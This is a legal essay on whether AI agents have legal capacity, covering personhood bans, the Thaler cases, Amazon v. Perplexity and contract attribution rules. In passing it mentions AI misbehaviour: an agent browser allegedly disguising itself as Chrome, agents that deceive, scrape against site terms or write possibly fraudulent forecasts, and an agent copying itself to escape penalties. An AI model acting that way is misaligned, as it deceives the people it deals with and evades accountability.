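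A Missouri House bill, the *AI Non-Sentience and Responsibility Act*, would bar AI systems from serving as officers, directors or managers of any legal entity. A similar Missouri Senate bill, *SB 1474* (2026), was in committee in February. A ban of this kind probably covers a program that an operating agreement puts in charge, even if nobody gives it the title of manager. But it might not apply to the internal management of an LLC from another state.

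### What AI management would require

Anyone who deliberately proposes letting software run a company at least has to say who answers for the company. In *Do AIs Dream of Electric Duties?*, Rhee (2026) argues that nothing, including AI, should operate a business unless the law can subject it to duties and hold it accountable. A manager has power over other people's interests and therefore owes fiduciary duties.

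For Rhee, an AI manager would first have to be capable of being a legal person. The owners would then write fiduciary duties into a contract with it and keep the right to approve certain decisions and to remove it. They would also monitor it, and potential liability to outsiders would give them a reason to do so properly.

Most of these safeguards depend on having owners. In a memberless LLC, nobody can approve a decision or dismiss the program, and nobody's money is at risk if monitoring fails. Rhee's conditions therefore suit software that manages a company for human owners. Arbel (2026) proposes the same basic structure in the "A-corp", which has human owners and AI managers. *Do AIs Dream of Electric Boards?* would also confine AI managers to private firms that aren't corporations, because mistakes at corporations could do more damage to outsiders.

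### Holding the key and owning the money

A program can control cryptocurrency without a company, but controlling an asset is different from owning it. The program needs only the key to a wallet, a secret number that authorises payments whether a human or a program uses it. The hacker who stole the bZeroX developer's key, for example, could move customers' money but didn't own it.

The 2022 amendments to the Uniform Commercial Code, a model for state commercial law, cover this kind of asset under the name "controllable electronic records". A person has control of a record if the system gives that person three things:

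- the power to enjoy substantially all of the record's benefit
- the exclusive power to keep others from doing so and to transfer control
- a way to show that they hold these powers, such as a cryptographic key

Control matters because a buyer who pays for the asset, obtains control and has no notice of anyone else's claim can take it free of that claim. An innocent buyer might therefore keep cryptocurrency that a hacker had stolen. Other law generally decides who owned it before the sale.

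The Code refers throughout to control by a "person", which it defines much as UETA does, without including software. A program that holds a key therefore doesn't have legal control. The same distinction applies to voting tokens. *Legal personhood corporate ownership and formation*, an online forum post, asks what would happen if "digital minds" cast most of the votes in a DAO company. The company's smart contracts might count those votes, but the tokens would still belong to people or companies.

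Suppose the paper-buying firm puts $60,000 of cryptocurrency in a wallet and gives its AI agent the key. The firm still owns the money. It also has control if it keeps a copy of the key, but if only the agent can use the key and the firm can't retrieve it, perhaps no person has control. If the wallet and the agent belonged to one of Bayern's LLCs instead, the LLC would own the money and could claim control through its program.

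## Where has the law refused software a capacity?

The Uniform Commercial Code keeps an AI agent from legally controlling a wallet only because its drafters defined "person" in the usual way. Other lawmakers and judges have directly considered what legal status software should have, and nearly all have refused to raise that status. A rule that AI is not a person may have no effect on the contracts an AI makes, so the wording of each refusal matters.

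### State laws against AI personhood

Idaho passed the first American ban on AI personhood in 2022. The statute, reprinted in *Idaho Legislation*, provides that, "notwithstanding any other provisions of law", AI, animals, objects and parts of the natural environment "shall not be granted personhood in the state of Idaho". A second sentence protects cities, companies and other entities that Idaho recognised as legal persons before July 2022. The ban is in the chapter of the code on parties to lawsuits, which suggests that legislators were thinking mainly about who can sue.

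A 2024 Utah law forbids governmental entities to grant or recognise legal personhood for AI or ten other categories, including plants, weather and atmospheric gases. Such bans often arose from disputes over legal rights for nature, with AI added late. In November 2024, voters in Everett, Washington, gave legal rights to the Snohomish River. A state legislator responded with a bill against such rights that also covered AI, according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026).

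By June 2026, The Regulatory Review counted nine states with laws or bills of this kind, none with an expiry date:

| State | Progress | Main terms |
|---|---|---|
| Idaho | Law since 2022 | AI "shall not be granted personhood" |
| North Dakota | Law since 2023 | The state's general definition of "person" excludes AI |
| Utah | Law since 2024 | Governmental entities may not grant or recognise AI personhood |
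| Tennessee | Passed both houses in April 2026 | The definition of "person" excludes AI |
| Oklahoma | Passed the House in March 2026 | AI may not have personhood |
| Ohio | Bill | AI may not be a person, and may not be a spouse, manager or property owner |
| Missouri | Several bills | One copies Utah's list; another bars AI from serving as a company's officer, director or manager |
| South Carolina and Washington | Bills | Both copy Utah's list |

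JD Supra's *Proposed State AI Law Update* (2026) reported the Tennessee vote in April, although The Regulatory Review still listed the bill as pending in June.

Sponsors of bills denying AI personhood had various reasons, and Kalantry (2025) asked some of them for *Legal Personhood of Potential People*. Tammy Nichols, an Idaho senator, wanted to protect human rights and to avoid the confusion of giving machines the same standing as humans or companies "in courts and contracts". A Utah representative told his colleagues that "a person is a person, and a tree is not". SAN's *States rush to deny AI personhood amid growing fight* reports that Oklahoma's sponsor compared AI to a hammer. The sponsor also wanted to stop companies from blaming their software for accidents, much as Air Canada seemed to blame its chatbot. California addressed this concern without mentioning personhood. Kalantry notes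 that defendants there can't escape a civil claim by arguing that their AI acted autonomously.

### What the bans leave alone

Idaho's ban doesn't affect the state's rule on contracts made by programs, although Nichols mentioned contracts. Idaho has enacted UETA, as have Utah and North Dakota. The ban would override UETA if the two conflicted, but they don't, because under section 14 of UETA the parties to an automated contract are the people or companies that use the programs. If an Idaho court made the paper-buying firm pay $60,000, it would not be giving the firm's AI agent any rights.

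Under UETA, software could become a party if another law first made it an entity. Idaho's ban prevents courts and agencies from making software an entity, so only the legislature can now do so, by changing the ban.

The ban doesn't define "personhood", so it is harder to tell what else it forbids. Suppose an Idaho court let an AI agent own the cryptocurrency in its wallet, but gave it no other right. On the Orthodox View, which treats anything with a single right as a legal person, the court would have broken the law. On Kurki's Bundle Theory, one right isn't enough to make a legal person, so the ruling might stand. The ban is less likely to rule out Chopra and White's proposal to give software authority to bind its user, because they expressly avoid making the software a person.

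The bans also do little to restrict companies run by software. In Bayern's method, the legal person is the LLC and the program is its property, so an Idaho court could enforce the LLC's contracts without recognising the program. It is less clear whether Idaho's ban would cover Delaware's proposed AI company, a new type of company. It would fall outside Idaho's protection for entities recognised before July 2022, but the ban would apply only if the company itself, not just the software managing it, counted as "artificial intelligence".

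Ohio's House Bill 469 goes further and would deny AI "the status of person or any form of legal personhood" (quoted in Ehrett 2026, *Artificial Intelligence and Theories of Personhood*). *Most States Are Regulating AI Despite President Trump's Opposition to State-Level Laws* reports that the bill would also keep AI out of particular roles, including manager and property owner. The ban on AI managers could prevent a founder from putting a program in charge of an Ohio LLC. Ohio's version of section 14 would continue to apply.

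Utah's law may not last in its present form. The Nonhuman Rights Project, which once asked New York courts to treat two chimpanzees as persons, has challenged it in court, arguing that it violates the separation of powers. As of June 2026, the court hadn't ruled.

### Can software be an inventor or an author?

The American computer scientist Stephen Thaler says that DABUS, an AI system he built, invented a food container and a flashing emergency light without human help. From 2018 he applied for patents in many countries, naming DABUS as the inventor. He wanted to own the patents himself and wasn't seeking rights for the software.

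In *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022), the Federal Circuit, which hears US patent appeals, held that an inventor must be a human being, so software cannot be one. The Patent Act defines an inventor as "the individual" who invented or discovered something, and the Supreme Court had already read "individual" to mean a human being in a case about torture victims. The Patent Act also uses the words "himself or herself" when it requires inventors to swear to what they believe. The judges wrote that they did not need to consider "metaphysical matters" such as the nature of invention. The Supreme Court declined to hear Thaler's appeal in April 2023.

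The UK Supreme Court reached the same result in December 2023 under a statute that defines the inventor as the "actual deviser" of the invention, which the court read to mean a natural person. Thaler also argued that he owned whatever his machine produced, as a farmer who owns a cow owns her calf. The court replied that this rule applies to physical things, not inventions. It added that the case might well have ended differently if Thaler had claimed that he was the inventor and had used DABUS as "a highly sophisticated tool".

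Thaler did win once, in July 2021, before Justice Jonathan Beach of the Federal Court of Australia. Beach observed that "inventor" is an agent noun, like "dishwasher", and can therefore refer to a thing as well as a person. He accepted that DABUS couldn't own a patent, but thought Thaler could, because Thaler owned and controlled DABUS. Under a similar rule in Roman law, a master owned whatever his slave acquired.

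Five judges of the same court unanimously reversed the decision in April 2022. Under the Australian statute, a patent can go to a person who is the inventor or who takes the right to it from the inventor. The judges concluded that this right must begin with a human. Australia's High Court refused to hear a further appeal that November.

Thaler's copyright case concerned *A Recent Entrance to Paradise*, a picture he said another of his AI systems had made by itself. The US Copyright Act doesn't define "author", so in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025) the federal appeals court in Washington looked at what the Act provides for authors. Copyright belongs to the author at first, so an author must be able to own property. Copyright usually lasts for the author's life plus 70 years, and some rights pass to the author's widow or widower. The judges thought these provisions made sense only if authors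 were human. One of their reasons for denying software authorship was that it can't own property, which they took for granted.

Thaler argued that a company can be the author of its employees' work. The judges answered that the Copyright Act only treats the company as if it were the author, and that a human still has to create the work. Thaler also argued that he was the author because he had built and used the system, but he raised this too late for the court to consider. On 2 March 2026 the US Supreme Court declined to hear the case, so the ruling stands.

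None of these courts stopped people from using AI to invent or create. In November 2025 the US patent office told its examiners to treat AI systems like laboratory equipment, so a person who conceives an invention with AI's help can still be its inventor.

Thaler insisted that no human had conceived the inventions he credited to DABUS, his AI system, and patent law has no equivalent of UETA's rule attributing a software agent's acts to the person using it. Under that rule, an order DABUS placed for food containers would have counted as Thaler's act. But because DABUS had supposedly invented a food container, nobody could have the patent, so Thaler, as the software's owner, lost out when the law refused to recognise it as an inventor.

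### Europe's electronic persons

The European Parliament came closer than any of these courts to giving software a status of its own. In a non-binding resolution in February 2017, it asked the European Commission, which proposes EU legislation, to consider six ways of dealing with damage that robots cause. Several were conventional, such as compulsory insurance and a compensation fund. The last was to treat the most sophisticated robots, in the long run, as "electronic persons responsible for making good any damage they may cause" (quoted by Ehrett). Parliament also suggested that electronic personality might apply where robots made their own decisions or dealt independently with other people, which could have included making contracts.

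In a 2018 open letter, more than 150 experts in robotics, law and related fields opposed making robots "electronic persons". They argued that the European Parliament had overestimated what robots can do and that no existing legal model suited them. Giving a robot the legal status of a human being would give it rights such as dignity and citizenship, they said, while companies and trusts rely on people to act for them. The experts also suspected that manufacturers would use electronic persons to avoid liability.

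Under the plan, an electronic person could have paid for damage only if somebody had given it money or insured it. Parliament's own proposals for insurance and a compensation fund would have provided the money without creating a new legal person.

An expert group advising the Commission concluded in 2019 that AI systems didn't need legal personality, because existing persons could almost always be held responsible for the harm. In October 2020 Parliament abandoned its suggestion and stated in a resolution on AI liability that AI systems have neither legal personality nor human conscience. The EU instead revised its rules on defective products to cover software. The revised rules apply to products put on the market after 9 December 2026, and victims won't have to prove that the manufacturer was careless.

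### Amazon and the uninvited shopper

Perplexity, an AI company, makes a web browser called Comet with a built-in AI agent, the Assistant. A customer who has logged in to Amazon can tell the Assistant to find and buy a product. The Assistant takes screenshots of the page on her computer and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for using the site. As Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) explains, only the customer's own browser communicates with Amazon.

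Amazon's terms require AI agents to identify themselves. In an October 2025 letter to Perplexity, Amazon (2025) complained that Perplexity's Comet was passing itself off as Google's Chrome browser. Amazon sued Perplexity the following month under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, and a similar California statute. To win under the federal law, Amazon had to prove that Perplexity had intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation, obtained information and caused at least $5,000 in losses within a year, according to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026).

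In March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney decided that customers' consent probably wasn't enough to authorise Perplexity's Comet assistant to enter their Amazon accounts. In a passage quoted by Search Engine Journal, she found strong evidence that Comet had entered accounts "with the Amazon user's permission but without authorization by Amazon". She relied on *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, a 2016 decision about a company that had its users' permission to enter Facebook. Chesney temporarily barred Perplexity from using AI agents in the password-protected parts of Amazon's site.

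On 4 August, the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, lifted the ban on Perplexity's Assistant accessing Amazon. The hacking law punishes "whoever" gains access without authorisation, and the judges read that word as meaning a person, citing a dictionary and a definition from federal firearms law. They described the Assistant as "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes" (quoted in McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). Since the Assistant couldn't be the one who gained access, and Perplexity's servers never contacted Amazon's directly, the judges concluded that the customer had gained access.

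They also worried that Amazon's reading would expose ordinary customers to criminal charges for using an AI browser. US courts read ambiguous criminal statutes in favour of the accused.

Thaler lost because software isn't an individual, and Perplexity won this appeal on the similar ground that software isn't a person. Neither outcome depended on how intelligent the software was. The judges in Perplexity's appeal limited their ruling to the two hacking statutes and the facts before them, so a company might still count as the one gaining access under those statutes if its own servers contact a shop or if it controls its AI agent more closely.

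On 18 August, Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to rehear the case, according to Yona on the legal website FindLaw. The court refused on 10 September, as MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reported. The case then continued in the trial court.

The judges on appeal didn't need to decide whether a customer's permission entitles her AI agent to use Amazon, because in their view Perplexity hadn't accessed anything. In a footnote, they added that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service. A customer can let software act for her, but doing so doesn't cancel the conditions she accepted when she opened her account.

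UETA doesn't help the customer either, because it doesn't require a shop to deal with anyone. If Amazon's system accepts the Assistant's order, the sale is probably still valid. Amazon would have a complaint about how she placed the order, and might close her account.

Attribution can hurt the customer, because if the Assistant's visit counts as hers, so does a breach of Amazon's terms. The law professor Eric Goldman, commenting on McCarthy's article, asks whether Amazon could now sue the users.

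On 21 September, Amazon filed a new complaint against Perplexity, just after it began blocking Muse, an AI assistant from Meta. Customers who sent Muse to Amazon saw a message that access by an "unauthorized AI agent" violated terms they had agreed to. Constantin (2026) notes in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* that both moves relied on contract law instead of hacking law. Amazon also accused Perplexity of telling the Ninth Circuit something inconsistent with what its own servers showed. The ruling depended on how Comet works, so the hacking claims could revive if the judges misunderstood it.

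### Rights, acts and existing effects

Some of these refusals deny software a right or status, while others restrict what it may do. Most leave the legal effects of its acts where they were:

| Refusal | Right or status denied | Acts restricted | Effects that remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idaho, North Dakota and Utah laws | Legal personhood | None | Programs' contracts still bind the people and companies that use them |
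| Ohio and Missouri bills | Legal personhood; in Ohio, also owning property | Managing a company | The same |
| *Thaler* decisions | Being an inventor or author | None | People can still protect work that they do with AI |
| European Parliament's change of mind | Electronic personality | None | People and companies remain liable |
| Ninth Circuit in *Amazon v. Perplexity* | Being a "person" under the hacking law | None | The customer is the one who uses the site |
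| Amazon's terms of service | None | Shopping without Amazon's consent | An order that gets through is probably still valid |

If the paper firm and its supplier were both in Idaho, the firm would owe as much as it would in a state with no ban. The supplier's terms could matter more, because if they had barred orders from AI agents, the supplier could have refused this one. But a supplier that wanted its $60,000 would be unlikely to object, and the firm would struggle to escape the order by arguing that it had broken the supplier's terms.

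## Do these rules add up to legal capacity for AI agents?

State bans on AI personhood leave an AI agent's orders as binding as before. Whether the agent has any legal capacity of its own is a separate matter. Under the rules now most widely in force, the four-question test for a capacity gives these answers:

| Function | Does it change legal relations? | Whose? | Who can undo it? | Can the software own, owe, sue or face suit? |
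|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forming a contract | Yes | Those of the parties using the programs | A party with ordinary grounds, such as mistake | No |
| Binding a user | Yes | The user's | The user, but rarely just because the act was unexpected | No |
| Serving as a legal agent | Probably not, on the prevailing view | The user's, by attribution instead | The user, if courts recognised limits on authority | No |
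| Owning property | No, though software can move assets | The owner's | The owner, if it can recover the asset | No |
| Suing and being sued | No | Claims and debts are the user's | Not applicable | No |
| Managing a company | Yes, where company law allows it | The company's | The owners, if there are any | No, but the company can |
| Holding a patent | No | A human inventor's or her successor's | Not applicable | No |

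An AI agent can greatly affect other people's rights and debts, but it has none of its own. Legal capacity is the ability to act in one's own name, so the agent doesn't have it for any of these functions. A capacity may still be forming gradually through rules that each seem modest.

### The argument that capacities are accumulating

Different writers supply different parts of this argument. Put together, it runs as follows:

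1. Software's acts already change legal relations.
2. Legal personhood is a bundle, so a legal system can grant it in parts.
3. Practices that last long enough tend to harden into legal status.
4. AI agents are therefore gaining legal status although nobody has decided to give it to them.

The argument supports its conclusion only if each premise is true and the effects that software already has are also parts of personhood, or at least steps toward it.

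### What software does and whose position it changes

Kolt (2026), in *Superintelligence and Law*, describes a founder who leaves three AI agents to handle a startup's market research, product design and investor pitch unsupervised. One collects material from websites whose terms may forbid it. Another draws on patent databases and may copy someone's invention. The third writes glowing forecasts that could amount to fraud. Kolt calls these agents "de facto subjects of law" because their conduct either complies with the law or doesn't, whatever their formal legal status.

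Kolt also expects AI agents to become users of the law. The research agent might buy data under a contract and have reason to sue if the seller didn't deliver. He acknowledges that it couldn't, because it lacks legal personhood and standing (the right to bring a case). As one workaround, he mentions that the agent could hire a human through a website such as Rent-A-Human.

Kolt is right about the conduct, but conduct can break a rule without the actor owing a duty. A driverless car that runs a red light has done something illegal, but no one fines the car. In the startup example, the data contract is between the startup and the seller, and the startup holds the right to sue. If the startup hired a person to file the lawsuit, the papers would still have to name the startup as the plaintiff.

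The law attributes each of these effects to a person. If the paper-buying firm replaces its one AI agent with 1,000, it may make 1,000 times as many contracts, but the agents will not be party to any of them. More automation lets the firm do more business and also gives it more ways to get into debt. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) argues that existing procedures are too slow to establish who is responsible for each of an AI agent's actions. But it starts from the position that the agent generally acts for a legal person, and when it discusses capacity, it asks whether that person has it.

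### Personhood in parts

In *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025), Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, propose asking which obligations it would be useful to give an AI system instead of what it really is. They describe personhood as a bundle of obligations, some owed by the entity and others owed to it, and compare it to property, which the law can also divide. A tenant, for example, can farm a field that she has no power to sell. A legal system could likewise let an AI agent make contracts and be subject to penalties without deciding whether it is conscious or should vote.

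A legislature could grant an AI agent one legal capacity and withhold the rest, which is consistent with the argument that these rules don't add up to legal capacity. But the power to bind someone else is not part of the capacity to bind oneself. The relevant incident of personhood on Kurki's list is making contracts for oneself without a representative. An agent that places orders for a firm has none of that capacity, however many orders it places.

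The gap would narrow if the law tied debts to a fund that the software managed. Novelli, Bongiovanni and Sartor suggest that if users were liable only up to the resources they had committed to an AI system, the system might be moving from a thin status, which they call legal subjectivity, to full legal personality. Stephen Martin's *Legal Personhood - Contracts* (2025), an online forum post, quotes this passage alongside a proposal by Diana Mocanu, a researcher in Helsinki, to give sufficiently capable systems a limited capacity to deal with assets assigned to them. The systems' liabilities would be paid from those assets. Both proposals draw on the Roman slave's fund.

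Suppose the firm sets aside $10,000 for its AI agent and a statute limits suppliers to that sum. The supplier that was expecting $60,000 now gets $10,000 at most, but the limit doesn't determine who owns the $10,000. If the firm goes bankrupt and its other creditors can take the money, the fund belonged to the firm. By contrast, when a company's shareholder goes bankrupt, her creditors can take her shares but not the money in the company's bank account.

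A separate fund therefore needs two protections. The cap protects the firm from the agent's creditors, but something else would have to protect the agent's money from the firm and its creditors. The Roman fund never had this second protection, because the master could take the money back.

Martin points out that caps of this kind would also need legislation. He mentions US proposals to limit AI developers' liability, including Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act. Limiting developers' liability would support the accumulation argument even less than capping users' liability, because it needn't set aside money for the software to manage.

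### Does practice harden into status?

Novelli and colleagues think American courts are unlikely to make AI systems legal persons on their own initiative. The systems might first need to gain legitimacy in practice, by exercising rights and filling social roles over a long period, much as corporations did. In another version of the chapter, they note that some authors think courts could act without legislation.

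An older thought experiment shows how this might happen. Solum (1992), in *Legal Personhood for Artificial Intelligences*, asked whether an AI could be a trustee, someone who legally owns property but must manage it for another person's benefit. He imagined three stages:

- A human trustee uses a program to invest, pay the beneficiaries and file tax returns, but makes the final decisions.
- The program invests better than people do, so those who set up trusts start requiring the trustee to follow its advice. One human now handles thousands of trusts and hardly looks at any of them.
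- Someone setting up a trust leaves out the human and names the program as trustee.

Trustees have a duty not to delegate the running of a trust to others. In a footnote, Solum observes that courts used to ask whether a delegated task was routine, and later asked whether delegating it was usual business practice. Under the later test, what trustees may legally delegate depends on what is commonly done, so Solum reasoned that if trustees commonly relied on AI, courts would come to accept it.

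Custom among trustees changes only what a human trustee may delegate. She still owns the trust property and is responsible for the losses. To be named as trustee, a program would have to be able to own the property itself, and custom can't give it that ability. Solum recognised that he couldn't assume the program held legal title, because that would assume the answer to his own question.

Solum took two objections seriously. One was that a program might lack judgment. Writing in 1992, he imagined a trust that required investment in Imperial Russian government bonds. When the revolution came, the software would buy more bonds because they had become so cheap. An AI agent of 2026 would be unlikely to miss a revolution, so this objection has lost much of its force.

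The other objection was that a program can't pay compensation or be punished. Solum replied that a program might carry insurance against careless mistakes, perhaps more cheaply than a human could. Punishment was harder to replace, although he thought deterrence would be unnecessary for a program incapable of stealing. Better software doesn't remove this objection, and we now know that AI agents can deceive people. Insurance also requires a policyholder and someone to pay the premiums.

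Solum distinguished legal capacity from practical competence. The law lets almost any adult serve as trustee of the most complicated trust, including people who would be terrible at it. Competence can also exist without legal capacity, so AI agents don't gain the legal position that goes with a job just by getting better at it.

His best point for the other side is that if a program runs thousands of trusts and a human would step in only if there were a lawsuit, it seems odd to call that human the "real" trustee of trusts she has never looked at. Attribution can look equally artificial when a firm's software makes a million purchases that nobody at the firm will ever read about. But the firm still pays for all of them, so attribution accurately identifies who owes the money even though it poorly describes who made the decisions.

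### How a court might get it wrong

Courts could also create a new legal status for AI agents through bad reasoning. Novelli and colleagues report a study by Nadia Banteka of how US courts decide whether an artificial entity is a legal person. The condition courts cited most often was a basis in statute (45%), followed by the right to sue and be sued (15%). They also cited the right to contract and the ability to own property, in combinations that varied from case to case with little explanation.

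These rights are normally consequences of being a legal person, so a court that treats them as evidence of personhood is arguing in a circle. Courts could apply the same argument to software. Martin imagines a judge who reasons that only legal persons can trade stocks, that an AI system has traded stocks, and that the system must therefore have some legal personality. He thinks apps that entrust money to AI systems might inadvertently create a limited personhood.

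Martin's example is AIXBT, a language model that runs an account on X and can send cryptocurrency by posting commands. Martin says it holds funds of its own and asks what stops it from entering a contract. A hack suggests an answer. Someone got into AIXBT's dashboard and made it send away 55 ether, worth about $100,000. Anyone suing to recover the ether would have to show who owned it, and the program's ability to spend it wouldn't settle that. The natural plaintiff would be the person or company that owned the ether.

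A judge could still make the mistake, particularly if the lawyers on both sides talked loosely about software that "makes contracts". But the mistake would be easy to point out on appeal, because the statutes on automated contracts refer to the programs *of the parties*. Banteka's figures also suggest that courts look first for a statute, and no statute on automated contracting makes software a legal entity.

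### When no user can be found

Attribution requires a person to whom the agent's acts can be attributed. Leibo and colleagues imagine an AI agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers, keeps running for years after its owner's death, and then causes harm. They expect ownerless agents to become common, and they don't think requiring a human sponsor for each one would be enough, because sponsors die or hide behind shell companies.

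An owner who hides behind a shell company still owes the money, but the creditor has to find her. When an owner dies, her software and cryptocurrency pass to her heirs like the rest of her property. An heir who knows about the AI agent and lets it keep trading has probably become its user. But an heir who doesn't know about the agent hasn't deployed or controlled it, and may not have benefited from it, so under the factors in UNCITRAL's guide it might have no user.

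If nobody is behind an AI agent, there is likely no contract under existing law, a result creditors won't like. A transaction under UETA needs two persons, and the Fifth Circuit held in the Tornado Cash case that someone who deals with code that nobody controls has no other party to contract with. Nothing in these rules makes the software a party in place of the missing person.

Leibo and colleagues propose letting courts act directly against the AI agent by seizing its operating funds or "arresting" its software. They take the idea from maritime law, where a claimant can sue a ship if its owner is abroad or unknown, and the court can sell the ship to pay the claim. They regard this as treating the ship as a person.

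But the ship doesn't have to own anything for this to work. Its value belonged to its owner, who is entitled to any money left from the sale after the claims are paid. A legislature could allow the same procedure against a wallet that an AI agent controls. Creditors of an ownerless agent could then collect from the wallet, as long as the court could obtain its key, without anyone having to decide whether software can own money.

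Leibo and colleagues say personhood would require what they call an address, a stable way to identify an entity and hold it to its obligations. A company has a registered name and an agent to receive legal papers, but an AI agent facing a penalty might copy itself and carry on under new credentials. They discuss preventing this through registration, backed by money the agent would forfeit for misconduct.

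The rules on automated contracts in UETA and the UNCITRAL texts provide no way to tell whether two copies of a program are one agent or two, or whether an agent is still the same agent after its developer replaces the underlying model. They don't need to as long as the firm owes the money, because it then makes no difference which copy placed the order. If the agent itself were the debtor, a court would need to know which copy placed the order before it could begin.

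### When the user could not have foreseen the act

Even a user who is easy to find may have a good defence against liability. Leibo and colleagues worry that owners will escape liability by arguing that they neither controlled nor foresaw what their AI agents did, while keeping the profits when things go well.

For contracts, this excuse usually fails because both UETA and UNCITRAL's 2024 Model Law generally attribute the AI agent's actions to the firm using it. If the firm later gets out of the paper order on other grounds, such as mistake, the supplier has no contract to enforce, and the $60,000 debt doesn't move to the AI agent.

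The worry is more serious for accidents. Liability for carelessness generally depends on what a person could have foreseen, so some victims may get nothing. But making the software liable would help them only if it had money, and whoever provided the money could have been made liable for that amount directly. Chesterman (2026) makes this point in *From Slaves to Synths?* about a driverless car with legal personality. The manufacturer could argue that the car should pay the damages, which would be "an empty formality" if the car owned nothing. Chesterman would instead require close oversight and financial security from the people responsible.

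### The comparison with corporations

Corporations are the obvious precedent for a legal status that grew without a plan. In the United States, they acquired constitutional rights one case at a time. Solum lists equal protection and due process, in a line of cases going back to a railroad tax dispute in 1886; protection against the taking of property without compensation; and freedom of speech, which the Supreme Court recognised in 1978. Courts extended corporate duties in a similar way. *Operational Agency* (2026) describes how courts held companies liable for wrongs that employees committed at work, and attributed the intentions of senior officials to the company.

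In all of these cases, though, the corporation was already a legal person. The railroad had property to tax and could go to court about it. Judges were deciding what other rights it could hold. An AI agent would first have to become a rights holder, and the accumulation of rules is supposed to explain how that happens.

Attribution also runs in opposite directions for companies and AI agents. A company can act only through people, so courts attribute people's acts to the company, and each new rule of that kind adds to what the company can do and owe. With AI agents, courts attribute the software's acts to the people and companies using it, so the better those rules work, the more the users can do and owe. Another century of such decisions would add to users' contracts and debts without giving the software any more legal capacity.

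Solum gives another reason for caution. A corporation may simply be a placeholder for the rights of human beings, since taking its property hurts its shareholders, though he notes that philosophers dispute this. If this view is right, courts had a reason to protect corporations that they don't have for AI agents, because when someone steals from a wallet that an AI agent manages, the owner can already sue.

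Chesterman likewise thinks the analogy fails because corporations are groups of people, whereas an AI system is something people made. He concludes that most legal systems could give AI legal personality, but that none has to and, for now, none should. One option he describes would let AI systems act for humans in particular fields, such as trading, but never in their own name. Another is legislation that reserves legal personality for humans and their institutions, partly to prevent "judicial drift".

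The argument that corporations are groups of people is weak when a company has no human members. If a court upheld one of Bayern's LLCs, it would be enforcing the rights of a legal person with no shareholders who could be harmed. An AI program could run that company for decades, and people might well stop distinguishing between the program and the company. This seems the most plausible way for practice to develop into something like a legal status for software, though the rights would still belong to the company.

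### Did anyone decide this?

Contract law's rules for software agents were mostly deliberate rather than accidental. UETA's drafters chose to uphold contracts that no human had reviewed, and UNCITRAL did the same in 2005. The UETA drafters also considered whether a program's act might count as the program's own, and decided it could not.

In 1999, the American drafters did not settle how far the rule would reach, leaving the courts to fit learning programs into the definition of an electronic agent. When state legislatures enacted the definition, probably few of their members were thinking about software that chooses its own suppliers and negotiates prices. So the legal effect of today's AI agents in the United States is partly a by-product of general wording.

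In 2024, UNCITRAL's delegates expressly included non-deterministic systems in the Model Law and attributed those systems' actions to the people who use them. They deliberately gave the systems' actions wider legal effect without giving the systems legal status.

Company law is a much better example of an accident. Legislators who allowed an LLC to survive the loss of its last member weren't trying to let a program run a business with no one overseeing it, but that will be the result if courts accept Bayern's method. Under Delaware's and Argentina's proposals, legislators would address the question deliberately.

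### What would count as evidence

Official titles are weak evidence of legal capacity. Saudi Arabia gave citizenship to a robot called Sophia in 2017, which Novelli and colleagues describe as largely symbolic, with no concrete effect on enforceable rights. In 2025 Albania's government said it had appointed an AI agent as minister for public procurement, as Leibo and colleagues mention. Neither announcement shows that the software can own property, owe obligations or sue. Another court decision upholding an automated purchase wouldn't show this either, nor would the seizure of a wallet by the method used for ships.

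Any of these would be much better evidence:

- A court orders software to pay a debt from assets that no person or company owns.
- A court lets software sue without naming a person behind it, and the damages go to the software.
- A user goes bankrupt and a court stops the user's creditors from taking the money that an AI agent manages, because the money is the agent's.
- A statute sets out when an AI agent begins and ends as an entity, and what happens to its property afterwards.

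The paper order shows how specific a judgment would have to be to give an AI agent a legal capacity of its own. Suppose the agent controls a wallet containing $80,000, and the supplier sues for its $60,000. If the court orders the firm to pay, the agent is a tool. If the court takes $60,000 from the wallet and returns $20,000 to the firm, the agent is still a tool, because the court is only collecting the firm's debt. The agent would have a capacity of its own if the court held that the firm owed nothing, took the $60,000 from the wallet as the agent's money, and refused to let the firm have the other $20,000. None of the rulings on trading programs, DAOs, inventions or shopping agents comes close to that.

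## How do these rules affect human oversight, and what reforms are proposed?

AI agents have no legal capacity of their own, but the rules that make their contracts binding still affect how closely people watch them. If contract law required a person to approve every order, skipping that step could leave a firm and its supplier without a contract, so both would want someone to read the orders. Section 14 of UETA and article 5 of UNCITRAL's 2024 Model Law remove that incentive. The paper firm's order for 5,000 boxes is as enforceable as it would be if the purchasing manager had carefully reviewed it.

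These rules weren't written to discourage supervision, and a firm can still check whatever it likes. But contract law gives it almost no reason to review a contract that is valid without review, so the incentive has to come from the consequences of mistakes or from regulation. UETA's rule on individuals' errors is a small exception, because it gives online sellers a reason to let customers confirm an order. The Future of Privacy Forum thinks this incentive is partly why many shopping agents still don't operate entirely on their own.

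### When the cost of mistakes is enough

Suppose the paper firm's AI agent places 10,000 orders a year, and a clerk could check each one for $4. Without checks, the agent makes one serious mistake a year, which costs the firm $20,000 after it resells the surplus paper. Checking every order would cost $40,000, more than the mistake itself. But if the serious mistakes all occur among the 100 largest orders, the firm can check just those for $400 and avoid the $20,000 loss. Liability then leads the firm to supervise the agent sensibly, without an official deciding which orders to check.

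This works because the supplier knows who the firm is, and the firm can pay, can roughly predict what will go wrong, and bears the whole loss. If the AI agent instead does $20,000 of damage to a stranger's computer system while hunting for lower prices, the firm will take this loss into account only if it expects to pay for it. If victims trace such damage to an agent's owner one time in 100, the expected bill is $200, and a $400 check no longer makes financial sense. The check also makes no financial sense for a shell company with $300 in the bank, even if every victim can find it.

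People who make contracts can partly protect themselves. A supplier can ask who is behind an AI agent, or insist on payment in advance. The owner of the damaged computer system could do neither, because they never dealt with the firm.

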